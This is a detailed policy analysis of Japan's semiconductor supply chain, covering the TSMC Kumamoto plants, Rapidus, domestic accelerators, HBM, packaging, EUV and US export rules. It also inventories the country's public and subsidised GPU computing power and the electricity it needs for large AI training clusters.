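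The promises about shortages guarantee Japan little extra supply. In the certified plans for both plants, JASM undertakes to run its lines harder in a shortage, and TSMC undertakes to "consult in good faith" (in translation) about supplying more to customers in Japan if the Japanese government asks. Both commitments are subject to the law and existing contracts. A plant that is already full has little extra output to offer, and TSMC could consult in good faith and still supply nothing more because it had already sold the wafers to other customers. METI wrote those terms in 2022 and 2024, before the move to 3 nm, but it used the same wording both times and may well have kept it.

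The promise concerns TSMC's customers, so it would not directly help a Japanese company building an AI cluster with accelerators bought from Nvidia, because that company is Nvidia's customer. To benefit directly, Japan would need a company with its own accelerator design for TSMC's 3 nm process. The certified plan for the second plant expected mainly Japanese customers, but for 6 and 12 nm chips, and METI set no quota. Culpium doubts that many of the 3 nm wafers will go to Japanese designers of AI chips. It expects most of them to be flown back to Taiwan for packaging and then used in Nvidia, AMD or Apple products.

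TSMC needed approval from Taiwan's government for the original Kumamoto investment in June 2024, and again for the 3 nm process in March 2026. If Japan wanted TSMC to bring a newer process to Kumamoto, it would probably have to persuade Taipei as well as the company. When METI certified the plants, it considered foreign influence and noted that a Taiwanese state fund held 6.4% of TSMC and that one of the company's ten directors was connected with the fund. Taipei's power over Kumamoto, however, comes from its right to approve investments abroad, which does not depend on its small shareholding or its link to the board.

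The history of the second plant is the best evidence that TSMC is in charge. TSMC chose the new process and then told the prime minister. METI approved the change eight months later, along with the loss of about half the monthly capacity it had originally agreed to support. The ministry was pleased with the more advanced chips, but Japan's main means of influencing the plan was to offer more money.

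Before paying for the next phase, METI could require TSMC to reserve some wafers for Japanese AI chips, or to give a Japanese designer priority in an emergency. The 2022 and 2024 terms contain no such reservation. TSMC might refuse, since it could sell the same wafers to larger customers on long contracts, but a reservation would add more to Japan's latent capacity than a few thousand extra wafers a month without one.

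### Japan's security or TSMC's capacity?

Takaichi called the 3 nm plan "very meaningful" for economic security, according to Focus Taiwan. METI has argued for some years that Japan needs more chip production at home. In 2023 it expected Japanese demand for logic chips below 40 nm to reach about ¥3 trillion in 2030, and proposed that plants in Japan be able to meet half of it. Kumamoto is a large part of how METI hopes to reach that target.

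The argument is a good one for carmakers and electronics companies, which use the kinds of chips that the first plant makes. Sony, Denso and Toyota are large chip users and also shareholders in JASM. JASM buys most of its blank wafers from Japanese suppliers and plans to keep stocks of materials, which should help it through a short break in shipping.

For AI accelerators, the sceptics are closer to the truth, because in normal times a 3 nm wafer from Kumamoto adds to TSMC's worldwide supply and benefits Japanese buyers no more than others. Reuters reports that TSMC also plans to start 3 nm production in Arizona in 2027, so Kumamoto will not be its first 3 nm plant outside Taiwan.

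A war or blockade around Taiwan would leave Kumamoto as one of very few places still able to make such chips, and the Japanese government would have much more bargaining power over a plant on its own territory. But American companies would want the same wafers, and the US government would probably support them. Japan could try to take over the plant, but it would gain the building and machines without any assurance that TSMC would keep supporting the process. Under the 2024 plan, about 500 of the second plant's 1,700 staff were to come from Taiwan. Losing them would make it hard to keep the yield up, and the remaining engineers would have to solve new problems without TSMC's help.

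Kumamoto is also exposed to earthquakes. One in July 2026 disrupted production at JASM, which had returned to normal operations by August 4 (Chiang, 2026, *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations*). A recovery within five weeks is encouraging, but the second plant stands next to the first, so a stronger earthquake could stop both. Rapidus is far away in Hokkaido, which gives Japan some protection if both projects succeed.

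Japan may get more lasting value from the workers JASM trains than from the wafers it makes. JASM planned to hire about 1,200 local workers for each plant. Those at the second would learn to keep a 3 nm line running at a steady yield, which is the experience Rapidus most lacks, and some could later move to Rapidus or another Japanese chipmaker. JASM limits access to technical information and can dismiss employees who leak it, so they could not simply take TSMC's process details with them, but they would bring a general understanding of how a good plant works.

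Japanese companies can get better terms when they have something TSMC needs. In August 2026 Sony and TSMC announced a separate venture in Kumamoto to make image sensors, for which Sony has its own technology. Sony will own about 60% of it and TSMC about 40%, according to Fukuoka Now's *Sony and TSMC establish ¥747 billion Kumamoto sensor venture* (2026). No Japanese company yet has a comparable AI chip design to offer.

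## Which parts of a training cluster would still come from abroad?

Japan can assemble AI servers, but it imports the accelerators inside them. In March 2026 Fujitsu began building "Made in Japan" servers at its Kasashima plant. The AI servers among them use Nvidia GPUs, according to Fujitsu (2026). Domestic assembly helps Fujitsu trace the main components, which matters to customers with sensitive data, but it gives Japan no other supplier if Nvidia stops shipping.

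To replace those GPUs, Japan would need HBM, a packaging line and an accelerator design with working software, in addition to the wafers that Rapidus and TSMC plan to make. Its chip plants would still depend on foreign machines.

### Accelerator designs and their software

Nvidia's lead comes from its software as well as its chips. Most developers write models in Python, and Nvidia's CUDA software turns that code into instructions for its GPUs. A rival chip needs its own compiler to do this translation, and engineers then have to find and fix the errors.

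Japan's national research institute RIKEN chose Nvidia GPUs for FugakuNEXT, a supercomputer due around 2030. They will work alongside a Fujitsu CPU, the general-purpose processor that coordinates a server. RIKEN explains in its *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System “FugakuNEXT”* (2026) that it wanted accelerators with an open software ecosystem and a record in large supercomputers. They also had to be widely available already, so that users could adapt their programs before the machine opened. No Japanese accelerator comes close to meeting those conditions.

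Nvidia would also supply the fast links between FugakuNEXT's GPUs. RIKEN is comparing two Nvidia layouts, one joining 72 GPUs through dedicated switches and the other joining four directly. Fujitsu has sketched a vendor-neutral network to connect the servers, which would make that network easier to buy from another supplier.

The lead architect of Fujitsu's MONAKA processor line presented its first chip in August 2026 as a made-in-Japan CPU, but TSMC makes the chip's 2 nm and 5 nm silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fujitsu's Monaka CPU stacks its entire cache on a separate 5nm die* (2026). The chip has no HBM or dedicated AI engine. Peddie (2026), in *Fujitsu Monaka exports AI chips globally*, expects the first such engine in MONAKA-X in 2029. In a roadmap published by METI, Fujitsu (2025) planned to strengthen its AI training offer by working with other companies' GPUs, and it does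 not present MONAKA as a substitute for GPUs in training.

Fujitsu is also designing an accelerator with state support. A project summary from METI (2026) shows four accelerator dies and four HBM stacks in one package with Fujitsu's CPU dies. Fujitsu intends to have the accelerator made in Japan. According to Japanese media reports cited by Asia Times (2026), Rapidus would make it at its planned second plant on a 1.4 nm process, with production by the end of the decade. METI is also supporting a 2 nm accelerator from IBM Japan, though IBM's American research arm will do part of the work.

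Both projects are for inference, which means running an already trained model. Training needs more memory and networking because the chips have to store intermediate results while they calculate how to change each parameter, and thousands of them have to combine their results at every step. A designer of inference chips can leave out much of that memory and networking. The two projects will still give Japanese engineers experience connecting large processors to HBM, which they would need for a training chip.

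Preferred Networks, the Tokyo company that develops the PLaMo models, already has chips that can train. Nakamura and Kawata (2026), in *The Making of AI Chips*, describe two generations, MN-Core and MN-Core 2, which TSMC made at 12 nm and 7 nm. MN-Core 2 has 1,024 matrix units, each with a peak of 384 billion FLOP per second in a 16-bit format:

1,024 × 3.84 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

About 254,000 of these chips would match the peak throughput of 100,000 accelerators running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. They would probably do less useful work, because their memory is slow. The company's next chips are designed to have 50 times the memory bandwidth of MN-Core 2, according to Preferred Networks' *PFN Starts Joint Research with Toyota’s Frontier Research Center* (2026).

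MN-Core's design also makes its software difficult to write. The chip has no data cache and no branch instructions, which leaves more room for arithmetic, but the compiler has to plan every movement of data in advance. When it can't find a valid plan, engineers have to repair the compiler or rewrite the model's code. Preferred Networks has adapted language-model training to the chip this way, so the approach works. But Nakamura and Kawata say that reproducing a bug sometimes takes a whole day, and that machine-learning programs often seem to run properly despite hidden errors. Using such a chip would be a large risk for a team attempting its first frontier run.

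Preferred Networks is now concentrating on inference. Its L1100 and L1400 chips are due in 2027, a year later than the company first planned for the series (Preferred Networks, 2024). Its next training chip has no launch date. The first MN-Core took about four years from the start of development to internal use. A similar effort starting now would produce a training chip around 2030 or 2031, and the software would need more work after that.

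SoftBank owns most of the British chip designer Arm and all of Graphcore and Ampere. Arm's technology is used in MONAKA and many other CPUs, and Ampere, in California, designs server CPUs, so neither supplies the accelerators Japan lacks. Graphcore, in Bristol, has designed chips that can train models, but it struggled to find customers before SoftBank bought it in 2024. SoftBank could assign engineers from all three companies to a Japanese accelerator, but most of them work abroad, and British or American export rules could apply to the designs they sent to Japan.

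Preferred Networks has the best starting point because it has built a training chip and the compiler for it. The government's accelerator subsidies for Fujitsu and IBM Japan will not produce a successor to that chip.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Japan's last large maker of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, was Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought it in 2013, including its plant in Hiroshima.

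HBM may soon come from Hiroshima. In November 2025 Nikkei reported that Micron planned to spend ¥1.5 trillion on an HBM plant there and start shipping around 2028, with up to ¥500 billion from METI. Micron would choose the customers, as TSMC does in Kumamoto.

Supply is tight in the meantime. TechInsights' *AI Memory Investment, Apple Price Increases, IBM 0.7nm and Physical AI* (2026) links large new investments by Samsung and SK hynix to AI companies' demand for HBM. Nvidia orders memory in enormous volumes, so a small Japanese chip designer would have much less bargaining power. If a Japanese accelerator used four stacks of HBM, as in METI's drawing of the Fujitsu chip, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 400,000 stacks. Buying finished Nvidia accelerators avoids that problem, because Nvidia has already secured the memory.

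Some Japanese companies are trying to do without HBM. Preferred Networks plans to stack DRAM directly on the processor, which allows many more connections between them, and expects higher bandwidth than HBM provides. It designed the L1400 so that one card can run a 70-billion-parameter model. That would help with inference, but the company would still have to buy the DRAM from another company.

SAIMEMORY, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing another kind of stacked memory, called ZAM, with Intel and RIKEN. NEDO has selected the project for funding, according to StorageNewsletter. SAIMEMORY aims to sell commercial products around the end of the decade, but it would need a manufacturer with a DRAM line, and accelerator designers would have to adapt their chips to the new memory. For a cluster built before 2030, the realistic choice is HBM from South Korean manufacturers or Micron.

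### Advanced packaging

TSMC packages most leading accelerators in Taiwan. It places the processor dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin slab with wiring much finer than a circuit board's, and mounts the assembly on a package substrate. AI chips in mass production usually use silicon interposers, according to DIGITIMES.

Interposers have grown with the accelerators. They now fit so poorly on round wafers that the shape limits package size, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). Rapidus wants to make them on square glass panels, 600 mm on a side. The market research firm TrendForce counts four interposers on a 300 mm wafer and 49 on a 600 mm panel, if each is eight times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That largest area is about 858 mm²,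 so the interposers would cover 39% of the wafer and 93% of the panel. If every interposer worked, 100,000 accelerators with interposers of this size would need about 2,050 panels or 25,000 wafers.

Rapidus has made a prototype panel. It began installing packaging equipment in April 2025 at a Seiko Epson plant near its factory in Chitose, and began full-scale operation there a year later, according to the trade site Design & Reuse. This is a research and pilot line, so full-scale operation does not mean that Rapidus can package accelerators by the thousand.

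Glass is fragile and warps in large sheets. Rapidus has hired former engineers from display makers such as Sharp, and their years of handling larger panels give Japan a real advantage. But display makers do not attach expensive processors and memory to their glass, and a fault at that stage can ruin every chip in the package. Rapidus also plans to install equipment for silicon interposers, according to 3D InCites' *Rapidus to Produce 600mm x 600mm Large Format RDL Panels* (2026), so it could use that established method if the panels prove too difficult.

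Rapidus will still depend on foreign suppliers for its panel line, which reportedly uses a system from the American company Lam Research (TrendForce, *Rapidus Reportedly Taps Lam Research Panel-Level Packaging System*, 2026). TSMC is expanding its packaging work in Japan (Wang, *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*, 2026). This could eventually end the need to fly accelerator wafers from Kumamoto to Taiwan.

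Packaging is nevertheless the missing step that Japan has the best chance of supplying itself, because the pilot line is running and Japanese companies make many of the materials. Rapidus could plausibly offer volume packaging between 2028 and 2030, around the time it hopes to make its first chips for AI data centers.

### EUV machines

Rapidus and TSMC's second Kumamoto plant both need EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Installing one takes only a few months, as Rapidus showed, but getting one is harder because ASML's output is limited and it needs a Dutch export licence.

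Japan's Nikon and Canon once led the lithography market and still make older types of machine. Canon also sells a nanoimprint system, which presses a patterned mask into a liquid coating, but no chipmaker uses it to mass-produce leading processors. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades turning EUV from a laboratory technique into a commercial product, so developing a Japanese version would probably take more than ten years.

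If ASML stops deliveries, a plant can keep using the machines it has, but they need regular service and spare parts. The US government could interfere with the supply of both. ASML makes its EUV light source in San Diego, and Washington has used the American parts in ASML's machines to press for limits on sales to China.

### What US law allows, and what Washington has done

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers American export controls. Besides goods leaving the United States, BIS can regulate a chip made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip plant does, so this could include accelerators from Taiwan and, later, from Chitose. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the type of chip, its destination and who will use it.

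As of December 2026, a Japanese company buying accelerators for its own data center in Japan does not ordinarily need a US export licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips going to groups of countries that include China and Russia, and extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Japan is in none of these groups.

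The Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company does need a licence to buy advanced chips. This requirement dates from 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The November rule also requires a licence for chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. A Japanese operator could therefore lose its easy access to Nvidia chips by renting them to such companies. It also cannot freely resell the chips, because BIS's presumption is to refuse requests to re-export chips such as Nvidia's H200 from other countries to China, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

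Rapidus will also have to consider who designs the chips it makes. BIS presumes that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule narrows how foundries and packaging companies can show otherwise. This should not prevent Rapidus from supplying a cluster in Japan, but it would add work and uncertainty to exports, which Rapidus needs to keep its plant busy.

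BIS has the legal power to go much further. According to JD Supra, a BIS rule issued in January 2025 required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. Japan was one of 18 partners with easier terms, but BIS had written that exception and could change it. The rule also covered the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In some cases it applied even to models trained abroad, if the developer had used chips made with American technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Exporting a frontier model trained in Japan on Nvidia chips could therefore have required American permission.

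BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. The text was still in the regulations early in 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, and the November rule then restored the earlier requirements by country. Washington can thus impose controls on allies by regulation, without a vote in Congress. It can also act quickly, since BIS released the November rule four days before it took effect.

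No US administration is known to have threatened to cut Japan off from AI chips. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the agency wants American technology adopted around the world. Japan is a close ally and a large customer. The most likely reason for a cut-off would be Japan deciding to start frontier training in breach of an agreement that Washington supported.

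In such a dispute, the US government could immediately stop shipments of new accelerators. It could also block software updates, spare parts, chip-design software and American equipment for Chitose, and put pressure on IBM over Rapidus' process licence. Accelerators already running in Japan would be harder to take away. BIS set a lenient precedent in May 2026, when it confirmed the controls on Chinese-owned companies but let legitimate data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they had. That permission applies "until further notice", so BIS can withdraw it.

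### Could Japan use its own suppliers as leverage?

Foreign chipmakers depend on Japan too. Commonly cited industry estimates from recent years give Japanese companies very large shares of several specialised markets:

| Product | Use | Japanese position |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Light-sensitive coating that records the circuit pattern | About 90% of the world market; makers include JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo |
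| Coating and developing machines | Apply the photoresist and develop the pattern | Tokyo Electron has about 90%, and nearly all of the machines used with EUV |
| EUV mask inspection | Finds defects in the master pattern, using EUV light | Lasertec is the only established supplier |
| Insulating film for package substrates | Separates the layers of wiring under a processor | Ajinomoto has over 95% |

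Japan is also strong in package substrates, and Ibiden is a major supplier of them to Nvidia. TSMC and the Korean memory makers could not easily replace these products. A chipmaker can take many months to test a new photoresist, because a small change in chemistry can lower the yield.

Japan has used this kind of power before. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, it tightened export controls on EUV photoresists and two other chip materials. Samsung and SK hynix faced weeks of uncertainty but kept their plants running, and the South Korean government began paying for alternative sources. Japan removed the last of the restrictions in 2023. The pressure weakened as customers found other suppliers, and it gave them a lasting reason to keep looking.

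An embargo would also be a poor way to get accelerators. If Japanese companies stopped selling photoresist to TSMC, they would disrupt production of Nvidia's chips, including those Japan wanted to buy. Chipmakers keep stocks of photoresist, so production would slow only after some weeks or months. An American ban on new accelerators would hurt Japan on the first day and cost Nvidia a small part of its sales. The Japanese suppliers would lose their largest customers and would probably lobby Tokyo to lift the embargo.

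These strengths are more useful as a deterrent. Washington has to consider that a severe measure against Japan could disrupt chip production in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona. Japan can also bargain in peacetime, for example by offering reliable supplies of substrates or photoresist in return for an allocation of HBM or packaging capacity. The government has some direct influence over these supplies because the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation bought JSR in 2024. Neither deterrence nor bargaining would make up for a missing accelerator design.

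The table gives rough estimates of how long Japan would need to replace each part, counting from December 2026. The estimates assume that Japanese companies can still buy foreign equipment and software in the meantime. Without that access, most parts would take far longer to replace.

| Part | Main supplier countries | Japanese source | Time to a Japanese replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server assembly | Taiwan, United States | Fujitsu, since March 2026 | Available now |
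| Training accelerator and software | United States | MN-Core 2, an older and slower chip; its successor has no date | 4–6 years |
| Processor wafers at 2–3 nm | Taiwan, South Korea | Rapidus; TSMC's Kumamoto plant from December 2028, under foreign control | 3–4 years |
| HBM | South Korea, United States | Micron's planned Hiroshima plant, under American control; ZAM | About 2 years for production in Japan, 5 or more under Japanese control |
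| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Rapidus' pilot line in Chitose | 2–4 years |
| Fast links between accelerators | United States | No commercial equivalent | 5 years or more |
| Chip-design software | United States | No full equivalent | Probably 10 years or more |
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with American parts | None | More than 10 years |

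## How much computing power do Japan's public and subsidised machines hold?

In late 2026, Japan's main public machines and SoftBank's clusters contain about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs, and smaller subsidised clouds add several thousand more. These GPUs span three generations and belong to many owners, and the largest single system has about 6,000. If foreign suppliers stopped shipping accelerators, Japan would have to train AI models on its existing ones.

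The 24,000 GPUs have a combined peak speed of about 32 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second) in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training. A cluster of 100,000 H100-class accelerators would have about 100 exaflops, three times as much. Noetra's planned cluster alone would have more than 24,000 GPUs, all of them newer.

### ABCI

The national research institute AIST opened the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) in August 2018 in Kashiwa, near Tokyo. It wanted to give Japanese companies and researchers a large shared machine for AI, which few could afford alone. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 prototype with 400 GPUs, a first version with 4,352 and a 2021 extension with 960 newer ones. Preferred Networks used ABCI to build its language model PLaMo.

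The present version, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s in 766 servers. AIST began bringing it online in November 2024 and planned to open all of it in January 2025. AIST does not seem to have upgraded the GPUs since, because the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026) still listed the same number and type in July 2026. Its peak 16-bit speed is 6.22 exaflops, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per GPU. The H200 is still useful for training, but Nvidia has since released the Blackwell and then the Rubin generation.

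ABCI's network suits large training jobs. Each server has eight 200-gigabit-per-second network adapters, one for each GPU. The switches form a fat tree with full bisection bandwidth, which means that half of the servers can simultaneously send data to the other half at full speed. Without this, GPUs on distant servers would have to wait for each other whenever they combined their results.

Companies, universities and government bodies can use ABCI. They submit jobs to scheduling software, which starts each job when enough GPUs are free. A job can use as little as one GPU, so a large training run may have to share the machine with hundreds of small experiments. To stop any one user from monopolising the machine, AIST limits the number of servers per job, the total server time and the length of advance reservations. AIST planned to relax these limits for ABCI 3.0 so that users could attempt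 larger projects, according to Takano and colleagues.

Companies still can't count on getting thousands of GPUs for months. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a commercial cluster built by the Japanese cloud company Sakura Internet, says private users can struggle to get stable access to ABCI at the scale they need because they share it with academics. A national project would get access more easily, since ABCI prioritises national research. METI funds the machine and oversees AIST, so it could probably clear most of ABCI for one training run within weeks if it accepted the disruption to other users.

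METI could not expand ABCI nearly as quickly, because a much larger machine would need another site. ABCI's server room is about the size of a basketball court, according to AIST's *ABCI 3.0*, and the site had 6 megawatts of electrical capacity in 2024. ABCI's 6,128 H200s would need 7.8 megawatts at their full rating of 700 watts each, by Epoch AI's method for estimating server power. GPUs rarely all draw full power at once, but AIST may have to limit the power of some during the heaviest jobs.

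AIST also runs ABCI-Q, a separate system with 2,020 H100s that it uses mainly for research on quantum computing.

### Fugaku and FugakuNEXT

Fugaku, in Kobe, is poorly suited to training large models. RIKEN and Fujitsu developed it for scientific simulation, and it began full operation in March 2021. It has 158,976 Fujitsu processors and no GPUs. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 141 on an H200 GPU.

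In 2024 a group from several universities and companies released Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter language model that they had trained on 13,824 of Fugaku's processors. They first had to adapt training software written for GPUs. The work was useful to the people involved, but a team with access to ABCI would have little reason to repeat it at a larger scale.

Applicants for time on Fugaku must pass a review by a separate registered body, according to RIKEN (2023). Running the machine costs about ¥14 billion in fiscal 2026, including about ¥13 billion for power, utilities and other operations, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia.

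Nobody can use Fugaku at the moment. Between November 10 and 13, 2026, attackers got into its internal management network through its public status page. RIKEN shut Fugaku down on November 14. On December 3 it told a government committee that the attackers had exploited a combination of settings, so a software patch would not have stopped them. RIKEN has not set a date for reopening, according to GameBusiness.jp.

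The attackers collected login keys from users' directories and tried some of them on other systems. RIKEN has found traces of this collection for 430 keys, but no evidence that research results leaked. The incident still shows the risk of training a valuable model on a shared public machine. A large model's parameters fit into a few terabytes, and anyone who copied them would have the trained model without paying for the training. A machine with thousands of outside users also gives attackers many more ways in than a company's private cluster.

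FugakuNEXT, with its Nvidia GPUs, would be far more useful for AI. In *理化学研究所を中核とした国際連携による「富岳NEXT」開発体制とその意義*, 松岡 and 近藤 (2025) set a goal of "zettascale" computing, or around 10²¹ operations per second, and want the machine to be Japan's most powerful research platform for AI development. If RIKEN is counting 8-bit operations with Nvidia's most favorable settings, as it does for its newest GPU system, FugakuNEXT would have about 250 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, 40 times ABCI's speed. But scientists in many fields will be competing for time on it, and Nvidia and Fujitsu have yet to deliver it.

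### RIKEN's GPU systems and the university machines

RIKEN installed two GPU systems in Kobe in 2026. RIKYU has 1,600 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and is for using AI in scientific research. RIKEN (2026) had scheduled its full operation for July, but it began on October 14. ROQUO has 540 of the same GPUs and connects conventional computing with quantum computers. NEDO paid for ROQUO as part of a research project.

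RIKYU is open to RIKEN's own staff and to researchers in two government programs for AI in science. They pay ¥300 per GPU-hour, according to RIKEN. At that rate, using the whole machine for 100 days would cost about ¥1.15 billion ($7 million). A company building a general model does not qualify under the present rules. RIKEN also plans to keep several language models running on RIKYU for researchers to use, which would leave fewer GPUs for training.

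Two university machines are similar in size. TSUBAME4.0, at the Institute of Science Tokyo, opened in April 2024 with 960 H100s, and companies can apply to use it. The universities of Tokyo and Tsukuba opened Miyabi in January 2025 with 1,120 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines a CPU and an H100-class GPU. These machines would add little to a frontier run, but graduate students and researchers can use them to learn to run training jobs across hundreds of GPUs, and Japan is short of people with that experience.

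### What supercomputer rankings measure

The TOP500, the best-known supercomputer ranking, orders machines by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Scientists need that precision because small errors in a simulation can build up over millions of steps. Training neural networks requires much less precision, so developers mostly use the faster 16-bit or 8-bit formats.

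The choice of number format can reverse a ranking. RIKYU has about one-eighth of Fugaku's 64-bit speed but is 7.23 times as fast in 8-bit, according to *スーパーコンピュータ 「理究（RIKYU）」／「ROQUO」について* (山本, 2026). In June 2025, ABCI 3.0 ranked 15th on the TOP500 and fourth on HPL-MxP, a test that allows shorter numbers. That November, SoftBank's largest cluster ranked first in Japan on HPL-MxP and third on another test, according to SoftBank (2025).

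Even the 7.23 figure exaggerates RIKYU's advantage for training. RIKEN gives RIKYU's 8-bit speed as 15.54 exaflops, so the ratio implies 2.15 exaflops for Fugaku. That is Fugaku's 16-bit peak, since its processors have no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. RIKYU's total also works out at 9.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per GPU, which a Blackwell chip reaches only with "sparsity", a mode that skips half of the multiplications. Developers rarely train with it. Moving from 8-bit to 16-bit halves the speed and turning off sparsity halves it again:

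15.54 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.9 exaflops

On this basis RIKYU is 1.8 times as fast as Fugaku.

Each Fugaku processor also has less memory than an H200, so data that fills one H200's memory would have to be split across at least five of them. The processors would then have to exchange over the network data that the H200 can read from its own memory, which would lower their utilisation.

GPUs with slow links between them can run separate jobs for many customers, and their total speed can be impressive, but they would train a single large model badly. Each RIKYU server can send 3.2 terabits per second for its four GPUs, which gives each GPU four times the network bandwidth of one in ABCI. RIKYU needs the faster links because its GPUs finish their calculations sooner.

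Ranking tests are also short. ABCI's TOP500 run lasted 33 minutes and used 416 of its 766 servers, according to Glenn Lockwood's page *ABCI 3.0*. A frontier training run lasts months, during which operators have to replace failed parts and restart from saved copies of the model.

### The subsidised private clouds

METI began subsidising private AI clouds because it worried about depending on foreign ones. Companies based in Japan had only about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, according to METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024). The government designated cloud programs as critical products under the Economic Security Promotion Act, which lets METI approve a company's supply plan and share its costs.

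In April 2024 METI approved up to ¥72.5 billion for five projects. Sakura Internet could receive up to ¥50.1 billion, the telecoms company KDDI ¥10.2 billion, Highreso ¥7.7 billion, RUTILEA and its partner AI Fukushima ¥2.6 billion, and GMO Internet ¥1.9 billion. In May METI approved up to ¥42.1 billion for SoftBank. The six awards total about ¥115 billion, less than a twentieth of what the state had given Rapidus by June 2026.

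The money can go towards computers, installation, maintenance and staff. In return, a company has to keep a minimum amount of computing running throughout its plan. METI asked for 0.75 exaflops from operators opening by mid-fiscal 2025, and 7.5 exaflops from those opening later, by the end of fiscal 2027. In 16-bit arithmetic, the first target needs about 750 H100s and the second about 3,000 Blackwell GPUs.

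METI gives higher marks to applicants that offer developers of Japanese AI models, including outside companies, more computing power for longer. On the application form, it also asks applicants to show that their cloud service will have at least 100 users and charge less than the market price. These are sensible conditions for helping start-ups, but an operator that divides its GPUs among 100 customers will have trouble offering several thousand to one of them.

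Sakura Internet received the most money. It installed about 2,000 H100s at its data center in Ishikari, Hokkaido, during 2024 and has since added newer chips. Customers of its managed service can book up to 55 servers with H200s or B200s for 30 days or more, according to Sakura Internet's *マネージドHPCクラスタサービスさくらONE*. At eight GPUs per server, that is 440 GPUs, which would be enough to train a respectable specialised model.

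*SAKURAONE* reports that Sakura connected its cluster with Ethernet and open-source network software instead of the Nvidia InfiniBand equipment that ABCI and RIKYU use. The company therefore has experience with network equipment that it can buy from several suppliers, but it still has only one practical source of GPUs.

KDDI opened a data center with Nvidia GB200 systems in Sakai, near Osaka, in January 2026. GMO rents out Nvidia H200 GPUs, and Highreso and RUTILEA have smaller sites in Kagawa and Fukushima. The program has therefore spread GPUs and skills around the country more than it has built any one large cluster.

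### SoftBank's clusters in Japan

SoftBank has the most AI computing power of any Japanese owner with published figures. By July 2025 it had over 10,000 GPUs in Japan, with a combined 13.7 exaflops (SoftBank, 2025). It bought more than 2,000 Ampere GPUs in 2023, more than 4,000 Hoppers in 2024 and more than 4,000 Blackwells in 2025. SoftBank says it opened another system with 1,224 Blackwells in December 2025 and plans to expand it to more than 4,000. The first 1,224 add about 3 exaflops.

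SoftBank's GPUs total nearly 17 exaflops, slightly more than all the public GPU machines combined. But SoftBank can't easily use them all for one training job. An Ampere GPU has about one-seventh of a Blackwell's 16-bit speed, so if the work were split equally, the Blackwells would be idle most of the time. Engineers can give slower chips less work, but the extra complexity is rarely justified for the oldest ones. The practical choice for a single job is the cluster of 4,000 Blackwells, which at about 9 exaflops is the fastest single system in the inventory.

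SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions trains Japanese language models on these machines, so SoftBank already has a team that knows how to run them. SoftBank also planned to start renting GPUs to outside customers in October 2026, according to w.media's *SoftBank to launch AI data center GPU cloud in Japan* (2026). It could not quickly move GPUs on long rentals to a national project.

METI has some influence over the clusters because it subsidised them. It can hold SoftBank and the other cloud companies to the plans it approved, but those plans only cover how much computing the companies will provide, so the companies can choose their own customers. To get a whole cluster for a national training run, the government would probably have to rent it at a good price or persuade the owner. SoftBank might agree readily because it is a founder of Noetra.

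### Electricity

All the public GPU machines and SoftBank's clusters together would draw a little over 30 megawatts at full load, by Epoch AI's method. Fugaku alone needs about 30 megawatts. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) reports that Noetra's cluster would need 140 megawatts. Japan therefore cannot reach that scale by filling spare racks in its present buildings.

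SoftBank plans two larger sites. In March 2025 it agreed to buy part of Sharp's former display factory in Sakai for about ¥100 billion. It aimed to open a data center there in 2026 with about 150 megawatts, enough for a cluster of roughly Noetra's size. It planned to expand the center later to more than 250 megawatts. The site already had buildings and heavy electrical equipment, which saves years of construction. KDDI's data center is also at the former Sharp site.

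The other SoftBank site is in Tomakomai, Hokkaido, where the company planned to start with 50 megawatts in fiscal 2026 and eventually exceed 300. METI agreed to pay up to ¥30 billion towards it. Hokkaido has a cool climate and plenty of room for wind and solar power. Its distance from most Japanese users matters little for training, which doesn't require fast responses to users.

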